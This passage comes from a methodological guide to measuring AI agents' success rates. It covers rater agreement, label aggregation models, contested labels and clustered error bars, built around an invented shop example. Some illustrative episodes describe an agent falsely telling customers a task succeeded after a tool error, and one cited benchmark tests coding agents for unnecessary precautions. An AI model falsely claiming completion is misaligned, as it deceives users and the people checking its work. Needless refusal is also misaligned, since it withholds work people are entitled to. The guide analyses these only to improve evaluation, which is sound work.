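| Tang and colleagues | Representative phone actions | 158 actions, 2 experts | 86.1% | Kappa 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Tang and colleagues | Borderline phone actions | 40 actions, 2 experts | 85.0% | Kappa 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| Han and colleagues | Conversations differing only in tool use | 23 pairs, 2 annotators | 78.3% | Kappa 0.66 | Not reported |
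| Harfi and colleagues | Assistants' responses | 258 ratings, 17 raters | Not reported | Alpha 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.76 |

Tang and colleagues' experts agreed almost as often on borderline actions as on representative ones. That could mean the labelling rules worked well even in difficult cases. But there were only 40 borderline actions, so the true kappa for them could be far below the kappa for representative ones.

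The approximate formula gives nearly the same intervals as the bootstrap for the phone actions. For the 23 pairs in *RideWay*, it gives a range from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the annotators' agreement might be barely moderate or close to perfect. They also agreed on all 17 pairs in another set, where the conversations differed in how often the agent addressed the user. That is encouraging, but the Wilson interval for 17 out of 17 still extends down to 82%.

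Han and colleagues also compared a person's pass-or-fail labels with those of a panel of three LLM judges on 75 episodes. The person and the panel agreed on 90.7% of the episodes, with a kappa of 0.81. The published interval, 0.70 to 0.92, is narrower than the intervals in the table partly because its confidence level is lower, at 90%. A 95% interval would start at about 0.68. The person and the panel agreed on all 30 episodes from the stronger half of the models but on only 38 of 45 from the weaker half, so an evaluator who used the panel on a different mix of agents could get quite different agreement.

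Harfi and colleagues compared their LLM judge with the majority view of the crowdworkers on the 45 responses that had at least three ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.59, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.79. They excluded a rater for agreeing too little with the judge, which may have raised kappa slightly. They had registered the exclusion rule in advance, which prevents researchers from picking whom to drop after seeing the results, but the rule still removes evidence against the judge. Screening raters by comparing them with one another would be safer.

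### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, did screen raters that way and excluded nobody. Their benchmark tests how voice agents recover when a caller interrupts them. In one study, crowdworkers chose which of two replies better moved the task forward. In another, they judged whether a reply recovered well from the interruption, for example by not repeating what the caller had already heard. Each study had about 30 people, who made 616 decisions to compare with those of two LLM judges.

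| Who is compared | Moving the task forward | Recovering well |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge and a person | 75%, kappa 0.51 | 71%, kappa 0.41 |
| Other judge and a person | 73%, kappa 0.45 | 74%, kappa 0.44 |
| Two people | 72%, kappa 0.43 | 73%, kappa 0.40 |

In every comparison, kappa is higher between a judge and a person than between two people. Salimi and colleagues explain that a judge is one rater that applies the same approach to every reply. The human labels come from many people who each rated about 20 items, and some were stricter or less attentive than others. The quirks of both raters therefore affect a comparison between two people, while only one person's quirks affect a comparison with a judge.

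Suppose every episode has a typical human answer, and each person independently gives it 80% of the time. Two people agree when both give the typical answer or both give the other answer, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of episodes. A judge that always gives the typical answer agrees with each person 80% of the time.

Now suppose that the typical answer is wrong in 10% of episodes, perhaps because the agent falsely claims to have finished the job and most people believe it. The judge is then right in 90% of episodes. An expert who is always right agrees with a person in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of episodes, which is less than the judge's 80%. The expert scores lower because she catches errors that other people miss. High agreement with people can therefore show that a judge predicts their usual answer well, but not that it is more accurate than they are.

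The differences between judges and people in *IHBench* are also small, ranging from 0.01 to 0.08 in kappa, and could be random error. Salimi and colleagues don't report intervals for their kappas. Each would have a margin of about 0.07 either way even if all 616 decisions were independent, and the true margin is probably larger because the decisions concern only 60 interruptions. On recovering well, the main judge had lower raw agreement with people than they had with each other, 71% against 73%, although its kappa was higher.

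A fairer test would compare the judge with the majority view of several people, and then compare each person with the majority view of the others. A majority is less erratic than one person, so scoring the judge against a majority but people against each other would give the judge an unfair advantage. In *ProactBench*, the judge's weighted kappa was 0.50 against individual ratings and 0.59 against the majority. Even the fairer test would not reveal mistakes that most people share.

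### What "substantial" agreement is worth

Researchers often describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial". Harfi and colleagues use the word for their alpha of 0.69, and Salimi and colleagues use it for the kappas of 0.75 and 0.70 between their two judges. The term comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They proposed this scale:

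| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They did not derive the boundaries from the consequences of wrong labels, and nothing in the paper suggests that a percentage based on labels becomes reliable once kappa passes 0.6.

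Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, was stricter. In *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), he advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, the alpha of 0.69 in *ProactBench* supports only tentative conclusions, and its confidence interval extends below 0.667, too low even for those. Krippendorff's cut-offs are conventions too, but he argued that the required level should depend on the consequences of being wrong.

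A kappa threshold gives little information about a served rate, because whether disagreements cancel out matters a great deal for the rate but barely affects kappa. In the running example, raters A and B have a kappa of 0.63, which counts as substantial. They disagree in 20 episodes one way and 15 the other, so their served rates are close, at 62.5% and 60%. Suppose instead that A had said "served" and B had said "not served" in all 35 disputed episodes. Their rates would be 70% and 52.5%, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.64, because two raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance.

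A low kappa can also mislead. The kappa of 0.19 for the improved agent indicates only slight agreement, but both raters put the agent's served rate at 95.5%. Even if adjudication settled all 14 disputed episodes the same way, the rate would be between 92% and 99%. The failure rate is much less certain in relative terms, since it could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

The same calculation for the original agent gives a served rate between 52.5% and 70%. This range is more useful than the word "substantial" because the shop can compare it with the threshold for its decision. Random error aside, the agent serves more than half its customers however the disputed episodes are settled. Whether it meets a contract requirement of 65% depends on how adjudication settles those episodes. Both conclusions assume that the raters are right when they agree, although users in the search study by Chu and colleagues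 sometimes rejected even unanimous labels.

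## Rater mistakes, ambiguous cases and real disagreement

Raters A and B disagree on 35 of the 200 audit episodes in the running example. Whether the shop can settle those episodes depends on why the raters disagree. One of them may have made a *slip*, such as overlooking a line in the record. The customer's request or the labelling rules may allow two readings. Or the raters may agree about what happened but apply different standards.

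### Why raters disagree

In the first of three invented episodes, a customer asks the agent to cancel a subscription. The cancellation tool returns an error, but the agent tells her the subscription is cancelled. Rater A misses the error message and labels the episode "served". This is a mistake, and A would correct the label after seeing the message.

Another customer wants a replacement kettle sent to her "usual address". Most of her past orders went to her home, but the last three went to her office, and the agent chooses the office. Rater A takes "usual" to mean the address she has used most often, while rater B takes it to mean the one she uses now. Both readings are reasonable, and the record doesn't show which she meant.

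A third customer gets the right refund, but only after the agent asks for her order number three times. The shop's *rubric*, or written labelling rules, allows "reasonable" delays. Both raters noticed the repeated questions, but rater A finds them tolerable and rater B doesn't.

The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls an instruction ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to infer the speaker's intent, and a task vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Usual address" is ambiguous, and the customer could clear it up by saying which address she meant. "Reasonable" is vague, so raters fill in their own standards.

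| Cause | More raters | A better rubric | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually outvote the mistake | Helps if it tells raters what to check | Usually corrects the mistake |
| Two readings | Show how opinion splits | Can say which reading counts, or that the agent should have asked | Settles one episode, but the next may go the other way |
| Different standards | Show how common each standard is | Can impose a limit, such as one repeated question | Applies the adjudicator's standard |

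Even expert labels contain mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 episodes that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, and rejected eight (27%, with a Wilson interval from 14% to 44%). In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot. Since only one person did the rechecking, some of the eight rejections may reflect a stricter standard rather than the annotators' mistakes.

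A clearer rubric can remove some disagreement. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators labelled 120 airline and retail episodes from τ²-bench without seeing any automatic verdicts. They agreed in 84% of episodes on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the company's policy. They then met once and decided to judge policy by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own violation would pass. When they separately relabelled the episodes for policy, agreement rose to 74% and the number of disputed episodes fell from 42 to 31.

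That improvement is smaller than it looks. Kappa stayed at about 0.3 because both annotators called more episodes compliant under the new rule. The rule now counts an agent as compliant if it books the wrong flight and then fixes the booking, so compliance rates from before and after the meeting measure different things.

Training has a limited effect on differences in raters' standards. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), a paper on test scoring, reports that strong differences between raters can persist despite strict quality control.

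Narrower questions may make raters more consistent, but the evidence is weak. For *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, four annotators each graded between 26 and 47 episodes. Their agreement with an LLM judge varied less on individual criteria (kappa of 0.67 to 0.72) than on whether the whole task had succeeded (0.64 to 0.92). But a kappa from about 35 episodes has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the wider range for whole tasks could be due to chance.

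Evaluators can look for mistakes by asking raters to check their own labels later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's labels and reasons without names attached and judged whether each reason made sense. They no longer stood by 11% of their own labels, and 37.6% of the pairs had at least one such label. Even after the researchers removed these errors, the pairs had an average of 1.5 different labels each.

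These sentence pairs had a history of disagreement, so both figures would probably be lower in an ordinary sample. Some annotators may also have changed their labels because other people's reasons persuaded them, not because they noticed a mistake. Still, the study found many mistakes and many lasting differences of opinion in the same data. An evaluator who treats all disagreement as error will therefore change some labels that were reasonable.

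### Estimating slips without knowing the true labels

If raters disagree because of slips, a statistical model can estimate how often each of them slips, even when nobody knows the true labels. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model in 1979. It assumes that every episode has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, which an *error table* records. These are invented error tables for three raters:

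| Rater | Chance of passing a truly served episode | Chance of passing a truly unserved episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

With the true labels, one could easily work out the error tables, and with the error tables, one could make a good guess at the labels. The model starts with neither, so it alternates between them:

1. Give each episode a provisional label, for example the majority vote.
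2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to fill in the error tables, and count the share of episodes labelled "served".
3. Use the tables and that share to calculate the probability that each episode is truly served.
4. Update the tables and the share using these probabilities, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimate of the served rate is 60%, and rater A fails an episode that B and C pass. If the episode is truly served, the chance of these three votes is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. If it is truly unserved, the chance is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. The probability that it is truly served is therefore

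(0.6 × 0.0245) / (0.6 × 0.0245 + 0.4 × 0.0855) = 0.30

The model's estimate agrees with A's rating, although a majority vote would have passed the episode. In the next update, the episode counts as 0.30 of a served episode and 0.70 of an unserved one in each rater's table.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when there are at least three raters and kappa is below 0.6. Two raters are not enough because very different error rates can produce the same labels. Each of these explanations fits raters A and B in the running example, apart from the small difference between the 20 episodes that only A passed and the 15 that only B passed:

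| Possible explanation | Implied served rate |
|---|---|
| Each rater mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures | 64% |
| Each rater fails 14% of successes but never passes a failure | 71% |
| Each rater passes 23% of failures but never fails a success | 50% |

Known labels for some cases can make up for a missing rater. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two raters, both language models classifying comments in code, but used 400 human labels to set its starting values. Known labels also help determine which label is which, because swapping "served" and "not served" throughout, and reversing every error table to match, would fit the votes equally well. Without known labels, evaluators can pick the version that agrees better with the majority votes, as in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026).

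The first explanation in the table leads to a common reading of raw agreement. If each rater is right with probability q and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.825

The solution is q = 0.903, so if both raters make errors equally often and independently, 82.5% agreement means that each is about 90% accurate. Both would then be wrong in only about two of the 200 episodes. If A were instead always right, B would be right in 82.5% of episodes.

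Suppose instead that the agent falsely claimed success in 20 of the episodes that both raters passed, and both believed it. Those episodes contain 40 wrong labels, and each of the 35 disputed episodes contains one more. In total, 75 of the 400 labels are wrong, for an average accuracy of 81%. Raw agreement is still 82.5%. In general,

average accuracy = 1 − (disagreement rate / 2) − share of episodes that both raters get wrong

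Disagreement of 17.5% therefore rules out an average accuracy above about 91%, but accuracy could be far lower.

Adding raters doesn't expose a mistake that they all make. If A, B and C all passed one of those false claims, the Dawid-Skene model with the error tables above would give a probability of more than 99% that the agent had served the user. Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that the error rate of a panel that weights votes by accuracy can shrink exponentially with the number of raters, but the proof assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Under that assumption, a panel of K raters who are each 80% accurate has an error rate of at most 0.5 × 0.8ᴷ, or about 0.6% for 20 raters.

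Raters who consult the same language model would break that assumption. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) warns that the Dawid-Skene model is unlikely to work well on labels from crowdworkers who do this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes models that allow for related errors. Even so, a mistake that every rater makes produces the same votes as a correct unanimous verdict. To find such a mistake, the shop needs other evidence, such as the database or the customer's next bill.

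### When both labels are reasonable

The Dawid-Skene model doesn't suit the case of the customer with two addresses, because it would treat one of the raters as mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers cases like this, where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. Evaluators normally use *forced choice*, where each rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each rater for a *response set*, a list of every label the rater considers reasonable. For an agent episode, the set could be "served", "not served" or both.

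In their framework, a forced choice depends on the rater's response set and on which label the rater picks when the set contains more than one. Leaving aside slips, this means that

share choosing "served" = share who find only "served" reasonable + (share who find both reasonable × share of those who then pick "served")

The difficulty is that a judge and a person may find the same labels reasonable but pick differently when forced. In this invented example, people and two LLM judges rate one episode many times:

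| | Only "served" is reasonable | Only "not served" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Served" when forced | "Served" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge Y | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the shop counts an episode as served if more than 60% of response sets include "served". By that rule, people and judge X pass this episode and judge Y fails it. But under forced choice, judge Y matches people exactly, while judge X looks far too lenient. An evaluator who validated the judges on forced-choice ratings, as is usual, would therefore wrongly choose judge Y.

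Guerdan and colleagues found that this happens with real judges. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, forced-choice validation selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In one comparison in the guide to their software, forced choice ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth. Their examples involve rating text for qualities such as toxicity and relevance, so the gap for agent episodes could be larger or smaller, depending on how often both labels are reasonable.

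More forced-choice labels would not solve the problem. In the example, people and judge Y both choose "served" for half of their forced labels, though 40% of people find both labels reasonable and judge Y never does. Evaluators don't need to collect response sets for every item. The guide suggests that collecting both forced-choice labels and response sets for about 100 items is enough to reconstruct the remaining response sets reasonably well. The shop should include some episodes on which A and B agree, since two raters who find both labels reasonable may happen to pick the same one.

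### Turning contested labels into a rate

Evaluators still have to combine the labels into a served rate. For the 200 audit episodes, the result depends heavily on how they treat the 35 contested ones:

| Treatment of contested episodes | Served rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as not served | 52.5% |
| Adjudicate them | 60% |
| Count each as half served | 61.25% |
| Exclude them | 63.6% |
| Count them as served | 70% |
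| Leave them open | 52.5% to 70% |

A majority vote needs a third rater, and it works well against independent slips. If each rater slips in 10% of episodes, a majority of three is wrong in 2.8%. Majority voting is less suitable when raters apply different standards. If 60% of all potential raters would pass an episode, a panel of five passes it 68% of the time, and a very large panel almost always does. The larger panel's label is more consistent, but it doesn't show that 40% of raters would disagree. If all 35 contested episodes were like this, a large panel would put the served rate at 70%.

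Reporting the average share of raters who say "served" would give 63% in that case, because each contested episode would count as 0.6 of a success. This average reflects the split in opinion, but it also includes rater mistakes, so an episode that failed still adds to the rate if one rater missed the error message.

Adjudication can use evidence that most raters missed. Some researchers bring in another rater, as in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), where a third annotator settled disagreements about computer-use agents. Others have the original raters discuss the episode, as in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which tests coding agents for unnecessary precautions, two experts discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Discussion can reveal a missed detail, but a rater may also give in just because the other is more confident.

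A complete set of adjudicated labels therefore doesn't prove that every episode had one right answer. Im's annotators could leave disputes unresolved, but they settled all 80, across 62 episodes. One annotator was Im and the other worked for the same organisation, so a different pair might have settled some disputes differently. In seven episodes, the customer confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent had made it. The annotators added a rule that the agent should still have made the change. That is sensible, but one could also argue that an agent shouldn't act after the customer has left. The annotators recorded their reasons for each decision, so others can examine and dispute them.

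Excluding contested episodes makes more sense for testing a judge than for estimating a served rate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, dropped four samples because the user had made no clear request and four more because several labels were defensible. A judge can't be right or wrong about such cases. But a shop's customers do make unclear requests, and if those were left out, the served rate would be measured on an easier job than the agent actually has.

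The remaining option is to report the bounds, 52.5% and 70%, which differ by the share of contested episodes. In Im's sample, the policy labels were still in dispute in 31 of 120 episodes after the second round, so their range would be 26 points wide. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a set of possible values when evidence about a judge's errors doesn't cover the agent in question.

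The bounds have a margin of error too. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors widens the shop's range to 46% to 76%. Labelling more episodes would narrow this range towards 52.5% to 70%, but no further. The bounds also assume that the 165 agreed labels are right, which is why the 71% in the earlier table can lie outside them.

To narrow the range further, the shop has to investigate the disagreements. Suppose it finds that 14 of the 35 were rater mistakes, 6 of them in episodes that were truly served. Correcting them puts the served rate between 55.5% and 66%. Suppose a clearer rubric then settles another 12, 5 of them as served, and changes no other labels when the raters apply it to all 200 episodes. The range is now 58% to 62.5%. Random error aside, the agent would miss the contract requirement of 65% even if the last nine episodes were all served.

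### Is there a true served rate?

Those nine episodes raise a more basic doubt. If careful raters can't agree on them, perhaps the agent has no true served rate for the shop to estimate. The argument has three premises:

1. A true served rate exists only if every episode has a true label.
2. In some episodes, careful raters who have all the evidence still disagree.
3. If careful raters who have all the evidence still disagree, the episode has no true label.

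The second premise has some support. The sentence pairs in *VariErr NLI* came from an earlier collection in which 100 people labelled each pair, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that most pairs still had more than one plausible label. But raters of agent episodes rarely have all the evidence. The customer with two addresses, for example, could end the dispute by saying which one she meant. The premise therefore applies to fewer episodes than the number of contested labels suggests.

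The third premise is doubtful when the label depends on a fact. Two accountants may keep disagreeing about whether an agent filled in a tax form correctly, but one of them can still be wrong. The premise is more convincing in the case of the customer who had to give her order number three times. Once everybody knows what happened, what counts as "reasonable" may depend only on the standards people apply.

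Even if all three premises are true, the shop has still learned something. If nine episodes have no true label, the audit set has no exact served rate, but any defensible figure lies between 58% and 62.5%, so a vendor who claimed 90% would be wrong.

The best reply rejects the first premise. Evaluators can define the rate relative to a stated population of raters and a decision rule, without assuming that each episode has a true label of its own. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the distribution of labels in a pool of raters as

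p(x) = Σ w(a) π(a, x)

For agent episodes, π(a, x) would be the chance that rater a labels episode x "served", w(a) the weight given to that rater, and p(x) the chance that a randomly chosen rater labels it "served". A decision rule then turns p(x) into a served rate, and different rules can give different rates, each correct for its own rule. Suppose 70% of the shop's customers would label each of the nine episodes "served". The served rate is 62.5% if a simple majority is enough, 58% if an episode needs 80% approval, and about 61% if p(x) is averaged.

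More labels make the estimate of p(x) more precise, but they don't make raters agree. Lail demonstrated this with 500 simulated three-sided dice, whose known biases represented how a pool of raters splits. With more rolls, uncertainty about the biases fell by almost three-quarters, but the estimated spread of outcomes hardly changed. Lail then used real human labels to compare ways of choosing which items to label further. Choosing the items whose split was least well known removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which also counts real disagreement. Simply choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. This suggests that the shop should spend extra rater time on episodes that few people have labelled rather than on those where a large panel has already split.

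Defining the rate this way could let a vendor pick lenient raters or a lenient rule. Publishing both before labelling begins makes this harder, and it lets buyers judge whether the raters resemble their own customers. A more serious objection is that a whole population can be mistaken, for example by believing a false report of a cancellation. Evaluators can avoid this by using the record to settle questions of fact and relying on the population only for matters of opinion, such as whether a delay was reasonable.

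The shop would need to sample raters as well as episodes. Raters A and B are only two people, and they could label thousands of episodes without revealing how much customers' standards vary.

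## Error bars when episodes are related

The shop calculated its first interval, 72% to 78%, as if its 800 episodes were independent, but they are four attempts at each of 200 tasks. If a task depends on a tool that the agent always misuses, all four attempts will fail. The last three then add no information, while attempts at three other tasks would have added some.

If attempts at the same task always ended the same way, the shop would effectively have only 200 observations, and its interval would run from 69% to 81%. The right interval lies between these two, depending on how similar the outcomes are within each task.

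### Measuring the resemblance

Suppose the judge's 600 passes fall across the tasks like this:

| Attempts passed, out of four | Tasks | Episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 118 | 472 |
| 3 | 28 | 84 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 28 | 0 |

If every attempt had an independent 75% chance of passing, only about 63 tasks would have passed all four times, and about one would have failed all four times.

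The *within-cluster correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures this tendency. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. To calculate it, score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, then subtract the average of 0.75, so that a pass becomes 0.25 and a failure becomes −0.75. Then take every pair of attempts at the same task and multiply their two values. The product is positive if the attempts had the same result and negative if they differed. The average product here is 0.1125. Dividing it by the variance of a single episode, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, gives ρ = 0.6. This means about 60% of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others, and the rest comes from luck in individual attempts.

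That value is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues had agents attempt each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Luck can still greatly change the score on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another.

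### From the correlation to the interval

Suppose there are G tasks with m attempts each, so n = Gm episodes, and each episode has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of a sum includes each episode's own variance plus a term for every ordered pair of related episodes. One task has m episodes and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair contributes ρσ². The total for one task is therefore

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

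Adding up G independent tasks and dividing by n², to turn the sum into a rate, gives

variance of the rate = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part, σ²/n, is the variance from the simple formula. Survey statisticians call the second part the *design effect*. For the shop it is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 1.5 points to 2.6, and the interval widens to 70% to 80%. The 800 episodes carry as much information as about 286 independent ones.

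Clusters often differ in size, and Miller gives a formula that also works in that case:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here s_ic and s_jc are the scores of two different episodes in cluster c, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair within every cluster. In the example the sum is 270, and the formula again gives 2.6 points. When every task has the same number of attempts, the shop can get practically the same answer more easily by calculating the pass rate for each task and then the ordinary standard error of those 200 rates.

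Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. Clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats maths problems in several languages, it raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, another reading test, which has far fewer questions per passage.

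Mustahsan and colleagues measure the correlation between attempts at the same question, but they recommend a confidence interval that divides by the total number of attempts, as if they were all independent. With 64 attempts per question and a correlation of 0.6, that interval would be about six times too narrow.

### More tasks or more attempts

For a fixed number of episodes, the shop gets a more precise estimate from new tasks than from repeated attempts. With ρ = 0.6, it could spend 800 episodes in these ways:

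| Tasks | Attempts at each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | 2 | ±3.8 points |
| 200 | 4 | ±5.0 points |
| 50 | 16 | ±9.5 points |

If the shop has only 200 tasks, extra attempts cannot reduce the margin below about 4.6 points, because chance still affects which tasks were chosen.

These margins are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the agent's performance on these particular 200 tasks, the margin would be 1.9 points, and the simple formula's 3 points would be too wide. In NIST's own comparison, the simple formula also gave unnecessarily wide intervals for accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Extra attempts are useful for measuring benchmark accuracy, and they also show how consistent the agent is. They help less with generalized accuracy, although comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the luck in task selection.

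Evaluators still need repeated attempts when they lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's performance. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero.

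### Choosing the cluster

Different tasks can also be related, as when several requests come from one customer, several questions from one document, or many tasks from one website. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right clusters for an average depend on how the evaluator drew the sample, and that correlation alone doesn't settle the choice. If she first picked a few websites out of thousands and then picked tasks on each, a repeat of the study would include different websites, so websites are the clusters. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly recommends clustering on whatever unit the evaluator selected at random.

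| How the evaluator chose the episodes | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Random requests from all customers, with four attempts at each | Task |
| Random customers, then several requests from each | User |
| A sample of manuals, then many questions about each | Source document |
| Ten websites out of thousands, then random tasks on each | Website |
| Random tasks on ten websites, for a claim about only those ten | Task |

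Clustering by website also accounts for repeated attempts at a task, because they all happen on the same site. For this reason, economists have often advised using the largest clusters available. Abadie and colleagues show that this can make the standard error far too large. They simulated ten million people in 100 groups, with a treatment that helped in half the groups and harmed in the other half. They drew about 100,000 people at random, so every group was in the sample. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004, and repeated sampling confirmed that the ordinary one was right.

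Ignoring a real cluster can be misleading even if the correlation within it is weak. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied 129 sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical agent, differences between projects accounted for only 3.4% of the variation. But taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the typical error from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. A weak correlation can matter this much because the design effect multiplies it by the size of the cluster.

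Qiu also found that the formula can predict the error well for the wrong reason. On a set of maths problems, with each combination of subject and difficulty treated as a cluster, the formula predicted a typical error 3.1 times as large as with a fixed mix, close to the measured 2.9 times. But the extra error disappeared once every sample contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. If the shop fixes the share of returns, exchanges and cancellations in every test, it shouldn't treat those categories as clusters.

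### When there are few clusters

Miller's formula uses the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters vary. With only ten websites, that estimate is rough and tends to be too low. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the values expressed by language models, cites a rule of thumb from economics that evaluators need about 50 clusters.

Bootstrapping whole clusters has the same weakness. Qiu drew many small tests from two benchmarks and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the score on the full benchmark:

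| Source of the problems | Clusters in the test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maths templates | 50 | 97% |
| Maths templates | 20 | 93% |
| Maths templates | 10 | 85% |
| Software projects | 8 | 91% |
| Software projects | 4 | 82% |
| Software projects | 2 | 53% |
| Software projects | 1 | 0% |

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe better methods than the standard formula. The *jackknife* leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how far the estimate moves. In simulations, it usually gave more reliable tests. In most cases they also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which creates artificial data sets by keeping each cluster together and randomly reversing the direction in which its results differ from a proposed value.

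With one or two clusters, an evaluator needs information from outside the test. Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the simple interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This raised coverage to 93–98% for tests drawn from few sources, including a single software project. Results from three earlier agents were enough to predict the typical error on SWE-bench Verified. But ρ varied about tenfold between agents, from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value estimated from other data could be quite wrong for a particular agent. Adding websites or projects is safer if the budget allows.

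### Raters are clusters too

Rater A applies the same standards to every episode, so A's labels also form a cluster. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares language models with human experts in mathematical modelling, sets out the usual way to describe such ratings:

Y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij

In the shop's case, Y_ij is the label that rater j gives episode i. It combines the overall served rate (μ), how well that episode went (α), how lenient that rater is (β) and whatever remains (ε). Labelling more episodes averages out α and ε, but β stays the same if the same raters label them.

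Suppose leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If two raters label everything, their average leniency has a standard error of 5/√2, or about 3.5 points, however many episodes they label. Raters A and B passed 62.5% and 60% of the audit episodes. This small gap is only weak evidence that the standard deviation among raters in general is below 5 points, because two people can easily both be strict or both be lenient.

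The average of A's and B's rates is 61.25%. Its margin is 6.1 points if the shop considers only the luck in choosing episodes, and 9.2 points if it also considers the luck in choosing raters. These are the approximate margins for several designs:

| Raters | Episodes | Labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, who both label every episode | 200 | 400 | ±9.2 points |
| 2, who both label every episode | 2,000 | 4,000 | ±7.2 points |
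| 10, with two per episode | 200 | 400 | ±6.8 points |
| 10, with one per episode | 400 | 400 | ±5.7 points |

Sharing the original 400 labels among ten people helps more than paying the same two people for 3,600 extra labels. As a rough rule, the shop should hire more raters when leniency contributes more to the standard error than the choice of episodes does. With A and B, leniency contributes 3.5 points and the episodes 3.1, so by this rule the shop should already hire more raters.

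The shop can leave out the rater term if it only wants to know how A and B judge the agent, but not if the rate is meant to represent raters or customers in general.

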